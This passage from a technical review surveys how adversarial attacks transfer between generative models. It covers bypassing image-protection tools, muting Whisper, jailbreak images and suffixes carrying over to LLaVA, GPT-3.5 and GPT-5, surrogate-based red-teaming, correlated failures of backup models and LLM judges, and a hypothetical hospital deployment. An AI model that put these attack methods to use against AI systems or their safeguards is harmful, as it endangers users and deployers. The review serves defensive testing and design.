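The evidence for this is good but indirect. DeepFloyd's second stage also receives a small copy of the picture, which the researchers left unaltered and which presumably helped it resist the attack. The other two pixel-space models had no such help. The search may also have failed because it was weak, although two more advanced attacks failed on pixel-space models as well. A more direct test would change a latent model's vectors by no more than the pixel budget and check whether its denoiser still worked.

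### How far the protection carries over

Xue and Chen also tried to clean protected pictures by adding a little noise and letting a diffusion model remove it. For pictures protected with AdvDM, the FID after editing was 297, compared with 166 for unprotected ones. Cleaning with a latent model left the FID at 300, which they attribute to the protection transferring well between latent models. Cleaning with DeepFloyd, a pixel-space model, lowered it to 161.

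DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion both learned to generate pictures from text, using images from the same large collection. A shared task was therefore not enough for the alteration to carry over, and the encoder is the more likely explanation. But cleaning with DeepFloyd also shrinks the picture, and cropping and resizing alone lowered the FID to 210, so some of the effect would occur with any method that discards fine detail.

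Later protections are designed to work on more generators. *StyleGuard* (2025) reports better transfer between versions of Stable Diffusion than Anti-DreamBooth, an earlier method that only raises the denoising error. StyleGuard also disturbs features related to a picture's overall style, which should depend less on any one model. However, versions of Stable Diffusion are similar to each other, so transfer between them is an easy test.

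*VOID* (2026) reports transfer to more distant models, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, which are transformer-based latent models. The pictures these models edited mostly showed strong colour drift and distorted content rather than pure noise. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) describes transfer from the older convolutional models to generators such as FLUX.1 Kontext as hard because both the architecture and the training signal differ. The milder damage in the *VOID* experiment fits this view, though it still made the pictures unusable.

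*VOID* attributes its success to a "generative consensus" shared by diffusion models, which implies that transfer depends on the task. The results for pixel-space models count against such a general claim, because the earlier protections hardly affected them even though they are also diffusion models. Replacing a generator's encoder and retraining only its denoiser could show how much the encoder contributes to transfer.

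### Why transfer is not enough to protect an artist

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested protection tools with millions of downloads. Simple steps such as enlarging the picture with upscaling software greatly weakened the protections, and the researchers concluded from a user study that people can easily bypass all of them. They warn that the tools give artists a false sense of security. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* reports that the off-the-shelf model Flux.1 can remove several protections when given a short prompt.

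Some simple steps fail against some protections. In tests by Xue and Chen, JPEG compression lowered the FID for AdvDM only from 297 to 296, although *GuardDoor* (2025) describes such protections as fragile to random noise and JPEG compression.

This hardly helps the artist, who has to publish the altered picture before knowing which generator or cleaning method an imitator will use. The imitator can try several and needs only one to work. In a normal attack, the attacker, who alters the input, has this advantage instead. A transfer rate that would be alarming in an attack on a security system may therefore be too low for a protective tool.

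### Why optimised audio attacks rarely transferred

By 2021 researchers had found that recordings altered to make a speech recogniser produce a chosen transcript almost never transferred to a second recogniser, even one trained in exactly the same way. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, ICLR 2022) investigates why.

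These recognisers cut the sound into short overlapping frames and summarise the frequencies in each with a fixed formula (MFCC). A recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then gives each frame a letter. The system merges repeated letters, so that "hheelllp" becomes "help".

The researchers first tried changing these parts in DeepSpeech, a recogniser of realistic size, but no change raised transfer above 0%. They therefore built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for one-second recordings of the numbers one to nine. They trained five copies with identical settings and made 4,050 altered recordings. An attack counted as transferring only if another copy gave the same wrong number that the attacker had chosen, which happened in 42% of cases. They then changed one thing at a time and retrained all five copies.

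| Change to the small recogniser | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten numbers instead of sound | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCC | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a letter per frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Sequences of four numbers instead of single numbers | 4% |

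When the recogniser gives each recording a single label, it is an ordinary classifier, and attacks transfer about as well as they did between image models in the same study. But feeding pictures through the speech system made transfer worse. The resistance to transfer therefore seems to come from how these systems process input and build output, not from anything special about sound.

The fall to 4% is close to what would happen if each of the four numbers transferred independently. At 42% per number, all four would transfer 3% of the time. Even at 90% per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer completely only 21% of the time. Models can therefore share a considerable weakness to smaller changes even when whole sentences rarely transfer.

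The five copies had the same design, data and task, so the experiment also shows that sharing all three does not guarantee transfer. But no single change had any effect in the DeepSpeech tests, so it is unclear how far the results for small recognisers apply to large ones.

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, found limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a newer transformer recogniser. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that the attacks on DeepSpeech were too specific to it, and that the robustness of the altered features may matter more for transfer than similarity between models. It cites an attack that included random noise in its search and transferred to a commercial recogniser from iFlytek. Varying the image during the search similarly helped the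 attacks on vision-language models transfer.

### Pretraining on unlabelled speech

Newer recognisers often learn from large amounts of untranscribed speech before they learn to transcribe. In this self-supervised pretraining, the model learns, for example, to predict hidden parts of a recording. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that such models are much more vulnerable to transferred attacks.

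They altered 85 recordings using two pretrained recognisers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and used a third to decide when to stop the search. The added noise had about 3% of the amplitude of the speech. They then tested the recordings on 12 other recognisers and measured how much of the attacker's chosen sentence each one transcribed, giving credit for single words. The scores were:

- 50% to 81% on six recognisers pretrained on the same kind of speech as the source models
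- about 20% on two recognisers pretrained on other or additional speech
- 6% to 7.5% on four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining.

If the attacker only wanted a wrong transcript, the attack succeeded fully on the first eight recognisers, with word error rates of at least 100%, and largely on the other four, with rates of 63% to 91%. Those four shared the task of transcribing speech with the source models, which was enough for the recordings to cause errors but not to produce the chosen sentence.

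Olivier and colleagues propose that a very specific goal depends on many features, so two models must share more of them for the attack to transfer. In a test on small image classifiers, their attacks aimed for an exact order of the most probable labels instead of one wrong label. As the required list grew longer, the transfer rate fell from above 30% to about 10%, the level of chance, while success on the source model stayed above 95%. Between small speech recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, 18% of attacks transferred when the goal was only to add the word "But" to the start of a transcript. Earlier attacks that targeted whole sentences had a transfer rate of 0%.

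The researchers argue that models trained to predict the sound itself must learn nearly all its features, and so have more in common than models that only learn to transcribe. The researchers did not measure this overlap. The role of the data is also less clear, because WavLM was pretrained on the speech used for the source models plus two other collections, yet scored only 22%. Its pretraining also included removing noise from speech, which might have made it more resistant.

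Attacks also transferred better between models that shared a component. Between recognisers fine-tuned from the same pretrained Wav2Vec2 model, attacks had letter-level success rates of 43% to 81%, compared with 3% to 47% between recognisers pretrained separately. This matches the results for soft prompts and for near-copies of vision-language models.

### Whisper and speech denoisers

OpenAI's Whisper is closer to a language model, with an encoder that processes the recording and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, showed that every size of Whisper is vulnerable to white-box attacks. Adversarial noise at 1% of the speech's amplitude raised the word error rate from 1.6% to 34% on the largest model and from 3.4% to 88% on the smallest English model. Whisper had handled random noise much better than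 a recogniser trained on less speech, but this robustness gave little protection against deliberate changes.

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 0.64-second sound to imitate the marker Whisper uses to end a transcript. When the sound was played before a recording, the model output no text for more than 97% of new recordings. The same sound often worked when Whisper was translating instead of transcribing, so the attack carried over to a second task on the same model. However, the researchers trained a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, so these success rates are not evidence of transfer between models.

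Two papers from 2026 disagree about such transfer. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested four attack methods on a small Whisper model, with source models that included Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. Whisper's error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. The paper suggests that the decoder uses surrounding words to correct sounds distorted by an attack.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction. Recordings built against a small Whisper model also misled a smaller and a larger Whisper model, as well as recognisers based on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Transfer could be easier in this direction, but the method also differs. It alters features from a self-supervised speech model and synthesises a new recording from them, instead of adding faint noise to the original. HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 are also self-supervised, so a shared representation could explain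 part of the success on them.

Speech denoisers, which turn noisy recordings into clean ones, are a harder case for both explanations. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports that inaudible attacks did not transfer between different designs, or even between three trained versions of one design, Demucs. Attacks built against two of these versions slightly worsened the third's output but left the speech intelligible. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which audible attacks did transfer between denoisers. If the size of the change to the recording explains the difference, denoisers may share a weakness that only larger changes can exploit.

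## Testing and designing high-stakes systems while transfer is uncertain

Hospitals, banks and public agencies have to decide how to use generative models before researchers know how large the shared adversarial regions are. For this situation, Cox and Bunzel proposed in November 2025 that developers test a system before release with attacks built on several surrogate models, some similar to the system and some dissimilar, and use the results to estimate the risk of transferred attacks.

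### Attacks from similar and dissimilar surrogates

An attacker could use any of a huge number of models as a surrogate, so no developer can test them all. Surrogates with the same adversarial regions would produce largely the same attacks, so the developer would ideally pick ones whose regions don't overlap. Because that overlap is hard to measure, Cox and Bunzel use the similarity between models as a stand-in, assuming that similar models share more of their adversarial regions.

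The developer first computes the CKA score between the target and each candidate surrogate. Surrogates that score at least r₁ form a high-similarity group, and those that score at most r₂ form a low-similarity group. The test needs at least one surrogate from each group and at least three in total, though five or more would be better. Cox and Bunzel suggest about 0.55 for r₁ and 0.35 for r₂, and advise developers to adjust both values by experiment.

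Testing with several surrogates is sensible. Images built against LLaVA's own encoder made 55% of its descriptions wrong, compared with 20% for images built against DINOv2, so a developer who tested LLaVA only with the DINOv2 images would have badly underestimated the risk. If an attack built on a dissimilar surrogate succeeds, the developer knows that an attacker doesn't need a model similar to the target. A failed attack is less informative, because one built on a more similar surrogate might still work.

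However, the paper reports no experiment, so it is unclear whether surrogates chosen this way reveal more weaknesses than the same number chosen at random. It also proposes estimating risk by regression but doesn't specify the regression. One of its arguments that complete testing is infeasible relies on a proof about poisoned training data, which is a different problem from finding misleading inputs.

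### What a CKA score measures

To compute linear CKA, the usual version of the score, a researcher runs the same inputs through two models and records each model's internal vectors. The researcher subtracts each model's average vector from all its vectors, then calculates the inner product of every pair of inputs. If Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of inputs i and j in one model and Lᵢⱼ is the same for the other model, then

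CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs i and j. This is the cosine between the two tables of inner products, with each table read as one long vector.

Here is an example with three networks and three inputs. The vectors in each column already average to zero.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 10) |
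| 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −10) |

Network B stores network A's vectors rotated by a quarter turn. Network A outputs the first number in each of its vectors, and network B outputs the second, so both give 2, −1 and −1. The rotation leaves every inner product unchanged, so all three sums in the formula are 40, and the CKA is 40/√(40 × 40) = 1. But Gupta and colleagues proved that an internal attack on one such network can fail completely on the other, so we can't use CKA to predict whether internal attacks transfer.

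Cox and Bunzel's test changes only the inputs, so this is not an objection to it. Network C is more of a problem. It outputs its first number, as network A does, and differs only in making the second number ten times as large. Its CKA with network A is 436/√(40 × 40,036), or 0.34, which puts the pair in the low-similarity group. Yet if the two networks compute their first numbers in the same way, every attack on the input transfers perfectly. CKA compares everything a model stores, including information that doesn't affect the output.

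### Where the thresholds come from

The thresholds of 0.55 and 0.35 come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional image classifiers. The CKA scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each threshold is about two standard deviations from the mean, so few pairs of these classifiers would qualify for either group.

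The same thresholds would make little sense for language models. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, independently developed language models scored from about 0.4 to 0.99, so a score of 0.55 would not distinguish closely related models from independently developed ones.

Klause and Bunzel also seem to average the similarity between every layer in one network and every layer in the other, which can understate how similar the networks are. Suppose a network has ten layers and the CKA between any two different layers is 0.4. If we compare it with an exact copy, 10 of the 100 pairs of layers score 1 and the other 90 score 0.4. The average is 0.46, so the copy would miss the threshold for high similarity, even though every attack on the input would transfer to it. Klause and Bunzel propose another score that averages only layers at similar depths, which reduces this problem. Cox and Bunzel suggest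 thresholds of 0.7 and 0.45 for this score.

The evidence for the regression is mixed. Klause and Bunzel trained a decision tree, which predicts a number by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs. The tree used the similarity of two networks and the number of layers in each to predict how often an attack built on one would succeed on the other. It did well on black-box attacks, with 74% to 96% of its predictions within one percentage point of the true rate, and nearly as well on one white-box method, the Carlini-Wagner attack. For all attacks together, it did worse than always guessing the mean, with an average squared error 2% higher for targeted attacks and 25% higher for untargeted ones.

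An attacker who downloads a surrogate has full access to it and would normally use a white-box attack. For white-box attacks as a group, the tree's predictions were 15% to 34% worse than guessing the mean.

Even the good predictions may depend little on similarity. The number of layers nearly identifies each network, so the tree could have learned how vulnerable each target is without using the similarity scores. The two most similar networks, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates. Rerunning the regression without the similarity scores would show whether they improve the predictions.

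How the study counted successes is also worth checking. With one standard method, 75% of targeted attacks transferred but only 46% of untargeted ones did. One would expect the opposite, because producing one chosen wrong label should be harder than producing any wrong label.

### Testing transfer is not mapping a subspace

In *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution*, a newsletter article published in May, Cox (2026) proposes collecting surrogates that differ widely in similarity, building attacks on each, and trying every attack on all the other models. She adds that CKA is only one possible measure of similarity. She writes that "any AI system can be mapped this way", but reports no results. Her claim is much stronger than that of the paper, which calls mapping adversarial subspaces "likely infeasible".

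Cox is right that a systematic procedure has advantages over trying prompts haphazardly. A developer can repeat it on each new version of a system and compare the results. She also points out that attackers can follow the same steps, which is a good reason for developers to do so first.

But the procedure produces a table of transfer rates, and the 2017 experiments on digit classifiers showed that such rates are a poor guide to the size of a shared region. To count directions, a developer would have to search for many independent attacks around the same input and test each one on the target, and nobody has yet shown how to do this for text. The paper's conclusion about mapping is therefore more convincing than the newsletter's.

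A transfer test is still useful if the developer applies the result only to the kind of attack tested. If 300 attacks drawn at random from a collection all fail, the true success rate for that collection is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce 300 failures in a row only 5% of the time. Other kinds of attack may succeed far more often. On GPT-5, altered images from a 2023 method succeeded in 3% of cases and those from a 2026 method in 79%, so a developer who tested only the older method would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 26.

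### When to assume transfer

Designers can base their assumptions on what a system has in common with models that anyone can download.

| Relation of a public model to the system | Evidence | Assumption before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same image encoder | Images built against a CLIP encoder misled LLaVA in 55% of cases and OpenFlamingo in 99.8% | Attacks transfer |
| Same base model with different fine-tuning | An image built against one model raised the harmfulness score of its near-copies from about 15% to between 40% and 60% | Attacks transfer |
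| One model trained on the other's answers | Suffixes built partly on Vicuna, which learned from ChatGPT's answers, often worked on GPT-3.5 | Attacks probably transfer |
| Same task but different components | Success rates on GPT-5 ranged from 3% to 79%, depending on the attack | Unknown |

These assumptions will sometimes be too pessimistic. For example, no image jailbreak transferred to the two-stage model in the forty-model study, even though the source models started from the same components. A developer can drop an assumption after testing it with several strong attacks. Until then, assuming that attacks transfer may add some unnecessary safeguards, but wrongly assuming that they don't leaves the system exposed.

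Keeping the weights secret helps because an attacker must then use a surrogate or send many queries, which the operator may notice. But it does not prove that a system is safe, since attackers misled GPT-5 without access to its weights. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor which public encoder and base model a product contains. If the vendor refuses to answer, the buyer should assume that the product contains public components an attacker could use as a surrogate.

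*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) argues that testers should attack the whole product, including its tools, data sources and user interface, because a model that is safe alone can become dangerous when connected to them. It also argues that tests should reflect what real attackers can do. An attacker who sends thousands of suspicious queries to a commercial system may lose access, while one who has a model's weights can usually break its safeguards by fine-tuning it.

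### Why backup models can fail together

Designers often add a second model to catch what the first one misses. The share of attacks that get past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose each of two models misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If 60% of the attacks that get past the first also get past the second, 6% get past both, and a single model that missed 5% would be better than the pair.

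Even 60% may be too low against a determined attacker, who can search for inputs that pass both checks. Schaeffer and colleagues built images that each jailbroke eight models, so adding models does not necessarily make this search hard for an attacker with access to all of them or to close copies.

A developer can estimate the second factor by running the same attacks on each check separately. The estimate uses only the attacks that pass the first check, so a trial of 1,000 attacks leaves about 100, enough to measure a rate of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also recommend testing safeguards separately, because a strong one can hide a weakness in another. They warn that two safeguards may be no better than one if both miss the same harms.

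Direct measurements of this overlap under attack are scarce, but ordinary errors give some indication of how alike language models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models to another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

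The 60% in this study is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the 60% in the example above is the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. The models in the study also weren't attacked. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that models fail independently.

Buying the second model from a different company removes only a small part of the agreement on errors. In the larger collection of models, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8. More accurate models agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A buyer can use the same comparison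 to look for a hidden relationship between two products.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that comes closer to measuring joint failure. Language models ranked job applicants for up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, independent rankings would have left only 0.3% of applicants without an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. Some of these applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any competent system would reject, so the 20% doesn't reflect shared error alone.

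Similar problems arise when one model checks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

Majority voting does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The weaker models in the vote may explain part of the shortfall.

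A designer could instead have a person review every question on which the models disagree. The majority of the 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but all of them were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one model was right in about 90% of the cases where the majority was wrong. Review would catch those cases, but the person would also have to check many questions that the majority got right. An attacker who could mislead all the models in the same way would avoid the review.

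### Training a model against transferred attacks

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed an early defence specifically against transfer attacks. They considered an attacker who can use any public model trained for the same task. They relied on other defences, such as secret training data and query limits, against attackers who train a new model or send the target many queries.

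The method trains an image classifier on ordinary pictures and on pictures altered to fool several public models. The researchers used four public models for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They chose one from each of several training procedures, such as ordinary training, adversarial training and training on corrupted pictures, because the training procedure affected the defence more than anything else they varied. This suggests that developers who follow Cox and Bunzel's proposal should choose surrogates that differ in training procedure as well as in CKA score.

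The table gives accuracy on ordinary pictures and under the most successful combination of 24 public models and 11 attack methods.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| *PubDef* | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The defence reduced accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, and it worked against attacks built with public models that the researchers had not used in training. But it failed on more than a third of the attacked ImageNet pictures. Its assumptions are also hard to apply to generative models today, because anyone can fine-tune an open language model to resemble a target more closely. Sitawarin and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their results are best seen as evidence that training against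 a varied set of surrogates can help.

### Limiting the damage

Because no current defence stops every attack, designers should also limit what a misled model can do. A model that can only draft an email can do less damage than one that can send it. Wang and colleagues point out that a combination of permissions may cause harm. An assistant might safely create and save a sensitive picture, and safely send ordinary emails, but emailing the picture to the wrong person would be harmful. Designers therefore have to restrict combinations of actions as well as single ones.

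For irreversible actions, a person can confirm the model's decision. This works best when the person sees the original evidence, because a reviewer who sees only the model's description has no way to notice its mistake. People see no relevant change in an adversarial image, so a reviewer who looks at the image will usually not make the same mistake as the model.

Human review also takes time, and reviewers who approve hundreds of correct decisions may stop reading them carefully. It is better to require approval only for actions that would be hard to reverse.

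Developers need to repeat their tests whenever they change the encoder, base model or fine-tuning, since one such change can stop attacks from transferring and another could let them transfer again. They should also repeat the tests when someone releases a closely related open model or a stronger attack, because either can leave the system more exposed even if it hasn't changed.

### An example from a hospital

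Suppose a hospital is considering an assistant that reads chest X-rays and drafts reports. The assistant contains a public image encoder and an open language model that the vendor has fine-tuned. Some of the X-rays come from outside clinics over networks the hospital doesn't control. The hospital handles 10,000 X-rays a year, 200 of which show an urgent finding, and it is comparing three policies. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

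| Policy | Urgent findings missed per year, without attacks | X-rays read by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors work without the assistant | 10 (5%) | 10,000 |
| Doctors read every X-ray, then see the assistant's draft | 6 (3%) | 10,000 |
| The assistant clears X-rays it considers normal, and doctors read the rest | 8 (4%) | 3,000 |

At three minutes per X-ray, automatic clearing would save doctors 350 hours a year. But because the encoder is public, the hospital assumes that attacks transfer. It estimates that the assistant would clear 60% of X-rays that show an urgent finding and have been altered.

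Under automatic clearing, altering an X-ray with an urgent finding raises the chance of missing the finding from 4% to 60%, so each altered X-ray adds 0.56 expected misses. The policy still outperforms doctors working alone if an attacker alters three such X-rays a year, but not if the attacker alters four.

The vendor offers a second model as a check and says that it misses 10% of attacks. If the two models failed independently, 6% of altered X-rays would get past both, and the hospital could tolerate about 100 altered X-rays a year. If 60% of the attacks that fool the first model also fool the second, 36% get past both, and the hospital can tolerate only six. The case for automatic clearing depends heavily on whether the models fail on the same attacks, which can't be determined from the vendor's figure. If the second model wrongly flagged 5% of the 7,000 cleared X-rays, doctors would also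 spend about 18 hours reviewing them.

If doctors read every X-ray before they see the draft, the alteration should not affect their own reading. At worst, the draft then gives no help, and doctors miss 5% of urgent findings instead of 3%. Even if an attacker altered every X-ray, the hospital would miss about 10 findings a year, the same as without the assistant. This holds only if doctors don't abandon a correct finding because the draft omits it, so the hospital requires a second doctor to agree before anyone removes a finding.

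The hospital decides to use the assistant but have doctors read every X-ray first. Rejecting the assistant would lead to about four more missed findings a year, so too much caution would also harm patients.

Without automatic clearing, doctors would spend the 350 hours reading X-rays when they could be treating other patients. If the hospital has a serious backlog, it could allow automatic clearing only for X-rays from its own scanners, where an attacker would first have to break into the internal network. Doctors would still read all X-rays from outside clinics and a random sample of the cleared ones. The hospital would review this decision after each update to the assistant.

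### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and other attacks.

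Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate and does not mention transfer. It permits redundancy without requiring developers to show that backup models fail independently, so two models that miss the same attacks could appear to be a safeguard. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to state its accuracy under attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the technical standards and benchmarks that will make them more specific.

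NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and defences, AI 100-2, is useful here mainly because it gives developers common terms for describing what they tested. For example, a claim that a system resists "black-box" attacks is informative only if readers know whether the attacker could send repeated queries, as NIST's use of the term allows. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no required level of robustness.

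The EU postponed its high-risk duties in 2026 through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes
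- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

The hospital's assistant would probably come under the later date. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an independent body has to assess them under the EU's medical device rules. Their manufacturers will have to comply with both those rules and the AI Act. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the Commission must also specify which AI Act duties may be limited for AI in regulated products.

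These duties could still change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making the medical device rules the main framework for such products, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing and certification companies, was still warning that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act.
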